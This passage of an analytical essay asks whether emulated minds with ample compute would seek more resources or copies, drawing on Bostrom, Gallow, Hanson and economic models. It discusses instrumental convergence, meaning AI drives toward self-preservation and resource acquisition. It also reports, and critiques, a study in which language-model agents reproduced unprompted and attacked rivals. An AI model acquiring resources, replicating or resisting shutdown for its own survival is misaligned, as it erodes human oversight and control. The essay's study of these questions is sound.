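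The aim of creating as many good lives as possible has no such end point. More compute could always support another life, and someone with this aim thinks the billionth life matters as much as the first. Karnofsky suggests that a growing population of digital people might eventually have to leave the solar system to find the energy and metal for more computers. Strictly speaking, a mind with this aim never has ample compute, because it always has an unmet want, but it is more useful to think of it as having enough for itself and wanting more for others.

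Other moral views favour restraint. Yudkowsky suggested in *Continuous Improvement* that we might not want to create so many people here if they would only divide up a limited pool of resources, and if plenty of people already exist elsewhere in a very large universe. A mind that agreed might still want resources, but would use them to give existing people longer lives.

### Editing one's own wants

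Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought an emulation might keep some of its human motives even after becoming far more intelligent, but warned that copying the brain or later enhancing the emulation could easily corrupt them.

These motives might look different in rich emulations than in the ones Hanson describes. Hanson expects emulations to value hard work and thrift, to care less than we do about novelty, art and travel, and to envy each other less. Oesterheld explains that much of this prediction depends on emulations being poor, since poorer societies today tend to hold such values. By the same reasoning, emulations with ample compute would be more curious and more envious. This is weak evidence either way, and Oesterheld thinks such arguments should shift probabilities by single percentage points at most.

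An emulation that can edit its wants can choose to be satisfied. If it were bored, it could spend resources on new discoveries, but it would usually take fewer resources to make itself love carving table legs, as Peer did.

Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to protect its present goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. An emulated mind might therefore refuse to remove its own desires. Suppose an emulated historian wants to know why a Roman town was abandoned. If she removes that desire, the question remains unanswered, and she has failed to get what she wants now.

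One exception Bostrom allows is an agent that has wants about its own wants. Such an agent seems likely to want less envy. Many people who envy their neighbours would rather not, but few people who love mathematics wish they didn't. Editing might therefore weaken the desire for status a good deal while leaving curiosity and moral aims unchanged. Yudkowsky's preferences fit this pattern. He would happily delete the inherited level of happiness to which people seem to drift back, but he is wary of anything close to tampering with boredom.

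All this supposes that emulations could make precise edits, and not just the few tweaks that Hanson allows.

### Whether a modest mind needs more resources

Suppose that, by temperament or by editing, the historian wants only to keep walking around Rome as she does now. According to a well-known argument, even she has a reason to gather resources. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. These include drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources.

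Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things are useful for almost any goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent whose goal extends into the future is more likely to achieve that goal if it survives to work on it, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival in itself. Resources can help it survive and achieve the goal, so it has a reason to want those too. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. For example, people have a reason to file their tax returns, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

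The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources first would delay the milk.

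Gallow then tests the thesis on an agent whose desires are random. He represents a set of desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could be, with higher numbers for worlds the agent likes better. He spreads probability over all such functions, gives the agent a decision, and asks which option it is likely to choose. He finds no general bias towards survival, new technology or resources, but the agent does tend to leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and prefer options that give it more choices later.

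Random desires are a poor model of an emulation's desires, because most humans want to stay alive for its own sake. Gallow's result about survival therefore has little bearing on the historian, but his point about trade-offs applies to her. She should go to Rome if she prefers an afternoon there to the extra safety she would gain by working.

Gallow's finding about later choices may matter more for emulations than for other agents. He distinguishes wanting more choices from wanting more resources, though he accepts that the two can overlap in particular decisions. They would often overlap for an emulation, since almost anything it might choose to do takes compute.

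### Safety from accidents

How much the historian should spend on safety depends on the danger. Suppose a fire breaks out every year in the building that houses her hardware and would destroy her if nothing stopped it. She can install sprinkler systems, each of which independently fails one time in 100. One system cuts her yearly risk of destruction to one in 100, two cut it to one in 10,000, and three to one in a million.

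Suppose she values avoiding certain destruction at a million times the yearly cost of a system. The first system is then worth 990,000 times its cost, the second 9,900 times and the third 99 times. The fourth is worth slightly less than it costs, so she installs three and goes back to Rome. If she valued her life a million times more, she would install only six.

Real protections can fail together, as when a flood disables every sprinkler, so a modest mind would need several kinds. But as long as each addition helps much less than the one before, more safety from accidents soon stops being worth the trouble for such a mind.

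### Safety from rivals

A fire doesn't get worse because she has installed sprinklers, but a rival may arm because she has armed. Economists often study this with a simple contest. Two parties compete for a prize worth V, and each party's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first can expect to gain

V × x/(x + y) − x

It should keep spending until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit, which happens when

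V × y/(x + y)² = 1

Both parties face the same problem, so in equilibrium they spend the same amount. Putting y = x gives x = V/4.

Suppose the prize is 1,000 units of compute and one side starts by spending only 10. The table shows each side's best reply to the other, in turn.

| Rival's spending | Best reply | Chance of winning with that reply | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90% | 810 |
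| 90 | 210 | 70% | 490 |
| 210 | 248 | 54% | 293 |
| 250 | 250 | 50% | 250 |

Each side ends up spending 250 for an even chance at the prize. If they had spent nothing and tossed a coin for it, each would have had the same chance and an expected gain of 500 instead of 250. But neither can safely stop spending alone, because a side that spends nothing loses to a rival that spends anything.

The waste grows with the number of rivals. With ten equal contestants, each spends 90 units, and together they use up 900 to win a prize of 1,000.

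Spending in this example stops at 250 because the prize is worth only 1,000. If the prize is survival, each side may value it far more than everything it owns. Each then spends all it has, and its chance of surviving is its share of their combined wealth. Suppose the historian and a rival start with ten units each, so her chance of surviving is 50%. She is content and stays at ten, while the rival doubles its holdings every year. After five years the rival has 320 units, and her chance has fallen to 3%, although she has lost nothing. No fixed amount of compute would keep her safe from a rival that could keep growing.

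The model assumes that a rival wants to fight and that the odds of winning depend on the resources each side commits. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, a mind may be safe with a small fraction of what its neighbours have. Gathering resources can also make a mind less safe. Gallow mentions that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition, so a mind that armed itself as a precaution might turn others into enemies.

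The two sides could also agree not to fight, if each could trust the other to keep its word. Bostrom suggests that agents able to change their own goals, and to let others check the change, could enforce deals this way. If both sides adopted a goal of keeping the peace, they could split the 1,000 units and save the 500 they would otherwise have used in the contest.

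## Whether a mind has reason to want copies of itself

A mind that wants to go on existing has a reason to keep a few copies of itself, so that one can take over if something destroys the original. But those copies can stay in storage until they are needed. A mind needs another reason to want many running copies, such as wanting company or thinking it good that more minds like it exist.

### Backups

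Suppose the emulated historian keeps three backups in different cities, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is one in a million, the same as for her three sprinkler systems. When one fails, she replaces it by copying one of the others.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, point out that a mind with a fixed number of backups has a fixed yearly risk of losing them all, so given enough time it is certain to lose them. If that risk is one in a million, its chance of surviving a million years is about 37%. They prove that a mind that wants to live for ever can have a real chance of it if it keeps adding backups, and that the number only has to grow with the logarithm of time.

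For example, she could start with three backups and add one whenever the number of years since she started grows tenfold. Her risk is nine in a million over the first nine years and 0.9 in a million over the next ninety. Each later period adds a tenth as much as the one before, so her risk over all of time is one in 100,000. In the billionth year she would have twelve backups.

All this assumes that nothing can destroy every backup at once. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks, such as a fault in the system that restores lost copies, to matter most in practice. If the yearly chance of such a disaster is 1 in 10,000, three backups leave her with a total yearly risk of about 1.01 in 10,000, and a thousand more would hardly lower it.

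More backups may make her less safe, because each is a file that someone could steal. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole a single copy of an emulation, millions of illicit copies might end up working as slaves. If she wants to survive, she therefore has a reason to keep only a few well-guarded backups.

Even these files help only if being restored from one counts as surviving. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a humanlike AI whose latest version, started from a March backup, denies responsibility for what her predecessor did in July. If someone had started that backup in a second body in March, nobody would blame it for what the first Shriya did in July, and the actual case differs only by a delay. But if that argument works, it also suggests that the restored Shriya is a different person from the one she replaced. The historian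 can reduce this worry by saving often, because losing five minutes is like dozing off, while losing ten years of work and friendships is much more like dying.

### Company, help and lasting influence

A running copy would give the historian someone to talk to who understands every joke. But it would also know all the historian's anecdotes, so it might be rather dull company until the two had lived apart for a while. Hanson expected copies in a large family to try hard to be different from each other. Either way, a historian who wanted copies for company would need only a few.

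She might also want copies to help with her work. Suppose she has to read ten archives for a book. She could make nine copies of herself and give each mind an archive, or she could run ten times faster and read everything herself. Both options use ten units of compute and finish on the same day, but if she reads everything herself, she remembers all of it, whereas ten readers have to explain to each other what they found. Copies are better if she is already running as fast as the hardware allows, or if the work has to happen in several places at once.

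The nine helpers would still exist when the book was finished. In 1994, Hanson thought some people would see the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. But in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that dying young may be a large deprivation for a mind that could have lived long, which would give such copies a strong claim to the resources they need to carry on. If the historian accepts that claim, the nine helpers would become permanent people, each wanting a virtual Rome.

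Copies could also carry on a cause. If an emulated person cares about protecting Roman ruins, a backup will preserve her values better than a running copy, which might change its mind. But only a running copy can vote or guard the ruins. If people who want to build over the ruins are multiplying, she may need to multiply too. This gives her an instrumental reason to make copies that, as in an arms race, has no obvious limit.

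### The neutral lawyer

Hanson's contract lawyer, who is neutral about copies, has none of these motives. She agrees to be copied if the copy would find its life worth living, which requires that it can afford some minimum standard of living.

Suppose that minimum costs 10 a year and a copy can earn 15. The copy could borrow the money for its hardware, so no one would have to give it any. With a loan of 40 at 10% interest, it would owe 4 a year and have 11 left. That is enough for a life worth living, so the lawyer would not object. If the copy earned 13, it would have only 9 left, and she would refuse unless someone gave it a starting fund of at least 10, which would earn the other 1 it needs each year.

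A real lawyer would also weigh a copy's company against the competition for work, so Hanson expects her to refuse to be copied below some minimum income.

However, the competition would cost her very little. Suppose there are 1,000 lawyers earning 15 a year each, and one more lowers everyone's earnings by 0.1%. She would lose 0.015 a year, while the other 999 would lose about 15 between them. Even a slight liking for company could outweigh her own loss. The others would have no say in the decision, and wages could fall a long way if a few lawyers copied themselves freely.

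With ample compute, she wouldn't depend on her fees, so she would have even less reason to refuse. A copy that also had ample compute would easily pass her test, but she would still have no reason of her own to make one.

### Whether a copy's life is more life for the original

A mind would have reason to want a copy of itself if the copy's years counted as its own. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1993) defended a well-known related argument, in which a surgeon divides your brain and puts each half into a new body. Both people wake up with your character and memories. If only one half had survived the operation, you would have survived, since people have lived with half a brain. It would be strange if you failed to survive because the other half survived too. Yet you can't be identical to both people, because they are not identical to each other.

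Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is continuity of memory and character, not identity, and one person can have that continuity with two later people. So before the historian makes a copy, she has the same kind of reason to care about the copy's future as about her own. If her hardware were going to fail tonight and a copy would wake up tomorrow, she would have little to fear.

In this case, enough of the original brain survives in each body. Parfit also believed that the continuity could have any cause, but he admitted that the division argument doesn't support that view. Someone who thinks the same brain must survive can therefore accept the argument and still deny that she would survive as a software copy. An emulation could hardly take this position, because it would mean she died whenever an operator moved her to another machine.

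It also doesn't follow that two futures are twice as good as one. The historian will never remember what her copy experiences after it is made, so if she gives something up to help it, she will remember the sacrifice but not the benefit. *Fission, sameness, and survival* contains the objection that, by Parfit's own definitions, the relation that matters would hold between the two branches as well as along each of them. Each copy would then survive in the other, even while they lived separate lives. This seems to me a reason to doubt the definitions rather than to make copies.

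The historian can get more life without settling these questions. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy would be a new person or another instance of the same one, but they point out that an existing mind can use extra hardware to live more by running faster. With one spare unit of compute, she can live two years in one calendar year and remember both. If she uses it to run a copy instead, two minds will each live and remember one year. A mind that only wants more life for itself should therefore choose speed, at least until it gets close to the limits of the hardware, where each further gain in speed takes more resources.

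### Whether an exact duplicate adds anything

Someone who cares about how much good experience the world contains, whoever has it, could run the historian's best afternoon in Rome on a thousand machines at once, with every detail the same. But if identical brains share one experience, 999 of those machines add nothing to the total.

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Bostrom argues that two identical brains have two experiences, a view he calls "Duplication". He calls the view that they have only one "Unification". If Unification were true, torturing someone would add no pain to the world when an exact copy of her suffering brain already existed elsewhere, which Bostrom finds absurd. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already. Under Unification, nothing we did could then cause any new pain or pleasure.

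The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defended Unification with a thought experiment. Two identical brains lie at opposite ends of a table, and someone swaps them one small piece at a time. If you start as one of them, no single step moves you across the table, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff inferred that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two identical streams of experience throughout, and that it makes no difference whether we say the brains changed places or exchanged their matter.

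Most copies wouldn't raise this problem, since their experiences would diverge as soon as they saw different things. It could arise if an emulation ran in lockstep on two machines to guard against breakdowns. On Bostrom's account, there would be one experience if the machines pooled their results after every basic operation, because they would then act as one computer, and two if they ran independently.

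I find Bostrom's arguments fairly convincing, but they show only that duplicates have experiences of their own. He sets aside whether there would be one person or two. A reply in the forum thread *are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life* accepts his argument and adds that there is no objective answer to whether you should want the second experience.

### Whether there is reason to create happy people

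Many moral views favour creating good lives, whether or not they are copies. Shulman and Bostrom explain that if creating good new lives is an important value, a future full of digital minds who flourish on few resources is immensely attractive, and failing to create it would be a catastrophe.

The opposing view, as the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, is that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". If we have duties only to people who already exist, a copy that nobody makes has lost nothing and has no complaint.

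Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view has implausible consequences, such as that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. They think most people would reject it for that reason, though a weaker version that gives extra weight to existing people may be more appealing. They also describe asymmetric views, on which we have strong reasons to avoid creating miserable lives but no similar reason to create happy ones. Hanson's lawyer behaves much as if she held such a view, because she would refuse if the copy's life would be bad, while a good life for the copy only removes her objection.

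Copies complicate Narveson's side of the argument. If a copy is another instance of someone who already exists, making it might count as giving that person more life, and Narveson could not object to calling that a benefit.

### Parents who care about their children

Economists have a model of how many children people want, which can be adapted to copies. Becker and Barro (1986), in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, assume that parents care about their children's welfare. With n children, a parent's welfare is

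U₀ = v(c₀) + α × n^(1−ε) × U₁

Here v(c₀) is the satisfaction she gets from her own consumption, and U₁ is the welfare of each child, which depends on the grandchildren. The altruism term α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to an only child's welfare. The term ε (epsilon) sets how quickly her concern for each child falls as the number of children grows. If ε = 1/2, a parent of four cares half as much about each child as a parent of one does, but twice as much about her children overall.

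Cost limits the size of the family. Becker and Barro show that if a child's lifetime earnings exceeded the cost of raising it, altruistic parents would want as many children as possible. This is true even if the child earns nothing until it grows up, because parents in the model can leave debts to their children. Hanson's lawyer reasons similarly when she accepts a copy that starts life with a loan.

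Human children rarely pay for themselves in this sense. Their parents spend money and time on them first, and the earnings come decades later. At 5% interest, a dollar earned in twenty years is worth 38 cents today. Becker and Barro also expect the cost of each additional child to rise eventually, as the demands on the parents' time and bodies increase.

A copy starts as a working adult, so its only cost is the hardware it runs on, and the hundredth copy needs no more hardware than the first.

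The table shows how much this could matter. I simplified the model by assuming that copies don't make further copies, and set α and ε to 1/2 and v(c) to the fourth root of consumption. The original starts with wealth of 100. The net cost of a copy is the cost of creating it and housing it for life, minus its lifetime earnings.

| Net cost of a copy | Number of copies | Consumption of each copy | Consumption of the original |
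|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 20 | 55 |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 206 | 0.2 | 18 |

As copies get cheaper, the original makes more of them and gives each one less. In Becker and Barro's full model, each descendant also consumes less when the net cost of producing one is lower. In my example, any consumption above zero makes a life worth living. If the original shared the lawyer's standards, she would not let a copy's consumption fall below the minimum.

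The original wants more copies when she is richer. If her wealth doubles while the net cost stays at 2, she makes about 36 copies instead of 17, and each still consumes 2. In the simplest version of Becker and Barro's model, extra inherited wealth likewise increases the number of descendants without making later descendants any richer. For a mind like this, having ample compute for itself would be a reason to make more copies.

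The result depends heavily on α, which nobody can measure for emulations. Hanson thought emulations might value copies more or less than people now value children. With α at 0.1 and a net cost of 2, the original makes three copies. But if a copy can pay for its own hardware and a life worth living, the original wants as many as possible even if α is tiny, because each copy adds a little to her welfare and costs her nothing. This assumes that wages stay the same as the population grows. Barro and Becker (1989), in *Fertility Choice in a Model of Economic Growth*, model wages and population together. If more minds mean lower wages, copies may stop paying for themselves.

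If α is zero, which is outside the range that Becker and Barro consider, the original's welfare depends only on her own consumption, so she makes no copies that would lower it. She might still make copies as an investment if she could take part of their wages. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt argue that parents may have too few children, from society's point of view, because they have no such claim on their children's income. With ample compute, though, the original would have little use for the profit, and she would be in much the same position as the neutral lawyer.

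### Language models that reproduced

Nobody can yet observe what emulations would do, but researchers have given language models the chance to reproduce. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents run by language models on a 30-by-30 grid in the style of Sugarscape, a classic simulation of simple creatures competing for food. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay still. It gains 50 units when it reaches an energy source and dies when its energy runs out. It can use 150 units to create another agent.

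The agents had no instructions to survive or reproduce. When energy was abundant, they reproduced anyway, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps with few deaths. Most reproduced soon after they had enough energy, while a substantial minority built up larger reserves first. Masumori and Ikegami thought this suggested an intrinsic drive to reproduce.

I think there are simpler explanations. Masumori and Ikegami ran this test with only one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and turned off the options to attack and share. The agents could then do little except move, stay put, send messages and reproduce, and the instructions listed reproduction as an available action. In an example they print from a related experiment, the agent also sees a list of its descendants. A model could easily take all this as a hint that it is supposed to reproduce.

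Small changes in wording could also have large effects. In a separate test, two agents faced each other with very little energy and no other source of it. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the researchers added a sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. These percentages are consistent with only six trials of each kind. The researchers didn't report trying the same sentence in the reproduction test.

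Even a robust result would be hard to apply to emulations. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models picked up survival-oriented reasoning from text written by humans, and *The Energy Society* (2026), which describes a similar simulation, treats language models as imitations of human behaviour for the same reason. The agent in the printed example wrote about the needs of its "colony", a word that isn't in the basic instructions. It may have been drawing on what people write about ants or strategy games, and people can write about those without wanting copies of themselves.

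## The view that selection decides, whatever most minds want

In 1994, Hanson based a forecast of a whole economy on minds like the contract lawyer in his example, who doesn't want copies but doesn't object to them. He argued that if even a few capable emulations agreed to be copied whenever a copy could earn enough to cover its costs, their copies would soon make up most of the workforce. The economy would then grow to support them, even if nearly everyone else preferred it to stay the same size.

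### How a few willing minds bring down the wage

The argument starts from a gap between what an emulation earns and what it costs to run. Suppose emulated lawyers earn 100 times their running cost. A lender can buy a machine, run a copy of a willing lawyer on it and collect repayments from her wages, and both gain. Other lenders can then make the same deal with further copies, who are just as willing because they have the same values. Each new lawyer lowers the wage slightly, and copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest level that any capable lawyer will accept.

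Most lawyers may refuse the deal, but Hanson thought this would make little difference unless they could forcibly stop others from accepting it. Many who refused would lose their jobs to copies, and a large share of all lawyers would be copies of one person.

How far the number of lawyers must rise depends on how quickly the wage falls. Suppose the running cost is 1 and the wage is

w = 100 × L^(−1/2)

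where L is the number of lawyers compared with the number at the start. Copying pays until the wage is 1, which happens when L^(1/2) = 100, so L = 10,000.

Wages behave like this if output rises with the square root of the workforce while the offices, land and other things that lawyers work with stay fixed. The owners of those things then earn as much in total as the lawyers do.

| Lawyers, compared with the start | Wage of each | Total wages | Total running costs | Left over for lawyers | Income of other owners |
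|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

If there were 1,000 lawyers at the start, their number could grow to ten million before the wage fell to the running cost. If just one of them was willing to be copied, and that lawyer's line doubled every month, it could fill all the new places in about 23 months. The other 999, if they made no copies, would then be about one lawyer in 10,000. If factories also multiplied the offices and everything else a hundredfold, the number of lawyers would have to rise a millionfold before the wage reached the running cost.

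In a comment on Econlib, Bill Woolsey asked why emulations would want as many emulations as possible to exist. He pointed out that in Malthus's theory the population grows because people want sex, but nobody makes an emulation as a side effect of having fun. He thought there must be a massive market failure if emulations' own choices led society to put all its resources into housing more of them.

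In the example, nobody has to want a large population. The lenders want a return on their money, and the copies are willing to exist. The growth in population isn't a market failure in the usual sense, because the income left after paying all running costs keeps rising until there are 10,000 times as many lawyers. The lawyers end up with no income beyond their running costs, but the owners of everything else gain more than the lawyers lose.

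The lawyers as a group would do best to stop at 2,500 times their original number. If one founder's copies made up nearly the whole profession and could act together, they might stop there. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that some families of copies would centralise their decisions to control prices. So one willing founder is enough only if her copies decide separately. If they decide together, a second family must undercut them. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says the wage for a job must fall to the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the cost of training, plus "whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete".

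*The Age of Em* rests on the same assumptions. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

### Limits set by values and limits set by subsistence

According to Hanson, copying could stop for two reasons. The population reaches a values limit if almost no capable emulation thinks copies are worth making at the going wage. It reaches a subsistence limit if a lower standard of living would make emulations so much less productive that their wages would not pay even for that lower standard.

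For example, if every lawyer thinks life is worth living only when they earn at least twice their running cost, copying stops at 2,500 times the original number. The lawyers' values set this limit, and every lawyer has income to spare.

If one of the original thousand would be content with a wage of 1.1 times the running cost, she and her copies would keep copying after everyone else had stopped. The others stop when the wage falls to twice the running cost, at which point there are 2.5 million lawyers. Her line continues until there are about 8.3 million lawyers in total. Even if the first 2.5 million all came from other lines and stayed in the profession, she and her copies would make up about 70% of it.

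Hanson thought values would certainly limit the population if they stayed as they are, because few people who would make productive emulations would work for a subsistence wage today. But copying changes which values are common. The first stage of this change is quick, because it only requires the most willing of the original minds to multiply. After that, values can change only as fast as minds drift with age or adapt to extreme circumstances. Investors would speed up the change by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay a loan.

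Selection acts on humans too, but slowly. The *Introduction* to Hanson's book calls the present a "dreamtime", when the world changes faster than genes or cultures can adapt, and cites the low fertility of rich countries as the clearest sign. Selection could act much faster on emulations, because a copy needs no upbringing and begins with all of its original's values. Children pick up many of theirs from other people.

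Whether emulated minds would have ample computing power depends partly on how close wages would fall to subsistence. One reviewer of Hanson's book asks whether "near subsistence" means 1% or 50% above it, and thinks Hanson hints at 50%. A copy that earned 50% more than its running cost could save for a few years and buy a reserve of hardware. At 1%, it would have to save for a century to cover one extra year of running costs.

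### The economy Hanson expects

Hanson expects a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, to supply nearly all the minds in the economy he describes, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Most would be among the most productive people alive, and each might have billions or even trillions of copies. These copies would form "clans", which io9 describes as a new unit of organisation. A clan could invest on its members' behalf and advise them using the experience of millions of similar lives.

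Hanson uses a doubling time of one month for the whole economy. He gives two reasons, which Caplan quotes on Econlib. The first is that some 3D printers can already print about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in five weeks. The second is that farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time between a week and a month.

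Woolsey asked what the emulations would be producing. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to survive, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. Such an economy could double every month without anyone in it becoming better off. Similarly, in the lawyer example, total wages rise a hundredfold while each lawyer gets poorer.

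Caplan finds the monthly doubling time absurd. In his view, growth that fast would have to get past hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning laws and shortages of key materials, and would meet new ones as it accelerated. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's current growth rate, and he thinks a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling is generous.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry began. He added that a city or nation that removed the obstacles first might quickly dominate the world. This applies the argument about willing lawyers to places: even if most governments kept their zoning laws, the economy would still grow rapidly wherever a government dropped them.

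Caplan has the stronger argument about how fast the economy would grow, since two earlier jumps in the growth rate are very little evidence for the size of a third. But selection would work without monthly doubling, as long as some minds multiply faster than others. Slower growth would mostly make it take longer.

### How long a minority needs

Suppose a minority starts at a fraction m of the size of a majority that never grows, and its own numbers grow at a continuous rate g. It catches up after a time

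t = ln(1/m) / g

A one-in-a-million minority that doubles every month is as large as the majority after about 20 months, because doubling twenty times multiplies its numbers by about a million. If it grows by 1% a year, it needs about 1,400 years.

| Minority at the start | Time to catch up if it doubles monthly | Time to catch up if it grows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10 months | 700 years |
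| One in a million | 20 months | 1,400 years |
| One in a billion | 30 months | 2,100 years |

A minority's growth rate matters far more than how rare it is at first. A minority that doubles every month needs only ten more months to reach the same size if it starts out a thousand times rarer.

Falling wages wouldn't stop the minority from growing before it caught up with the majority. If both groups did the same work, the workforce would only have doubled by then, and a wage that began at 100 times the running cost would still be about 71 times that cost.

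If the majority also grows, g is the difference between the two growth rates. Two clans that each double every month keep the same shares, however fast the economy grows.

A group can also lose its share of the population without losing its share of the wealth. Hanson thought people who owned a bit of everything, including firms that lend to emulations, could stop working and still keep getting richer. Suppose a static majority owns half of an economy that doubles every month and reinvests nearly all its returns. After 40 months, its members might be only one in a million minds, but they would still own almost half of the economy, and each would have far more than ample compute.

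### Minds that copy for the love of it

Hanson thought the minds that most enjoy having copies would become more numerous at first, then fall behind in both wealth and numbers. The money spent on a copy could instead have paid for training or a factory, which might have paid for more copies later.

Suppose two clans each start with 1,000 units of wealth, and each copy needs one unit. Every year, the first clan spends all its wealth on copies because it loves company. Many of these copies have no suitable work, so the clan's wealth grows by 10% a year. The second clan spends half its wealth every year on copies and half on training and equipment, and its wealth grows by 20% a year.

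| Years | Copies in the first clan | Copies in the second clan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 8 | 2,144 | 2,150 |
| 20 | 6,727 | 19,169 |
| 50 | 117,000 | 4,550,000 |

The second clan catches up in eight years, and after fifty years it is about 39 times as large. A clan too reluctant to make copies would also fall behind, because a copy with a good job is often the best investment available. Hanson expected that in the long run selection would favour whatever values produce the highest return on a clan's wealth, counting its spending on copies, skills and leisure as investments.

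Leisure is on that list because workers can get more done overall if they rest. Hanson expected selection to remove only "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't add enough to long-term productivity. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander feared that minds on drugs would never think about anything except the task in front of them. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that workers who take breaks are more productive, and that a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. He also thought love and sex could help people form useful relationships. The historian's Rome might survive selection if an afternoon there made her a better historian, though the nine units of compute would count against it.

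Selection would also change how minds feel about ending. Suppose a clan can send copies on ventures that each cost one unit of money and have a one-in-ten chance of earning 20. A copy that fails runs out of money, loses its machine and stops running. A clan that sends out 100 copies spends 100 units and can expect about 200 back, while a clan that regards each failure as a death sends none and falls behind.

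But a clan that staked everything on a single venture would probably be gone after one try. Hanson thought evolution would therefore favour minds that value short-run returns roughly logarithmically, so that losing half their wealth matters as much as doubling it. Such minds would accept the loss of one copy much more readily than the loss of the whole clan.

### How much selected minds would save

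Hanson's claim that selection favours the largest sustainable population came from *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), by the economists Hansson and Stuart (Hansson is a different person from Hanson). They modelled a population whose size depends on its members' preferences, and natural selection acts on those preferences. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that best promote survival and reproduction given the available resources, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. Its members act as if they cared about future generations exactly as much as their own.

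They also follow what economists call the golden rule of saving, which is to build up the amount of capital that allows the highest lasting consumption. For example, a family estate might have a yearly output equal to the square root of its capital, and have to replace the 5% of that capital that wears out each year.

| Capital | Output | Needed for replacement | Left to consume |
|---|---|---|---|
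| 25 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 225 | 15 | 11.25 | 3.75 |

The golden-rule amount of capital is 100. If each person needs one unit a year to live, the estate with that amount can support five people, while the other two estates can support only three. A family can support fewer descendants if it saves too little or if it accumulates capital without end.

Selected minds would therefore not want ever more of everything. Once the estate has 100 units of capital, replacing each extra unit takes more output than the unit produces, so the family stops adding capital. In Hansson and Stuart's equilibrium, the economy grows again only if something changes, such as the technology.

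Collins (2013) points out in *Natural selection and saving* that people in rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule would require, although saving in some Asian countries comes closer. Either human preferences aren't in this equilibrium, or the model leaves out something important. He suggests that one possible omission is risk that hits everybody at once.

### Why children share half a parent's genes, and copies might not

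Sexual reproduction could also be part of the explanation. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers asked how much people should discount the future if natural selection had shaped their patience.

He imagined a rare gene that makes a mother give something up now so that her daughter can benefit one generation later. The daughter has an even chance of carrying the same gene. For the gene to keep its share of the population, the daughter's benefit must be twice the mother's loss. If the population is growing, the benefit must be larger still, because one additional birth is a smaller share of a larger population.

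If mother and daughter are equally well off at the same age, a mother who is indifferent to this trade will lend or borrow at an interest rate i that doubles her money in one generation, plus an allowance for population growth:

e^(iT) = 2 × e^(ρT), so i = ln(2)/T + ρ

T is the length of a generation and ρ (rho) is the growth rate of the population. Rogers takes ρ to be about zero, since the human population hardly grew for most of its history. With generations of 28.9 years, as in Taiwan in 1906, the interest rate is about 2.4% a year. He thought this agreed reasonably well with actual interest rates.

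The 2 in the formula comes entirely from the daughter's one-half relationship to her mother. An exact copy shares everything with its original, so the 2 becomes a 1, its logarithm is zero, and only population growth remains:

i = ρ

Rogers didn't discuss copying, so this is an inference from his model, but his formula already gives this result when the saver is also the person who benefits. The result also agrees with Hansson and Stuart's model, which has no sexual reproduction and a discount rate equal to the population's long-run growth rate.

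At a discount rate of 2.4%, the family with the estate would stop accumulating capital at about 46 units and consume about 4.5 a year. Exact copies in a population that had stopped growing would not discount the future at all, and would build the capital up to 100 units. After enough selection, emulations could therefore be considerably more patient than people, and their economy would be larger even though none of them wanted growth for its own sake.

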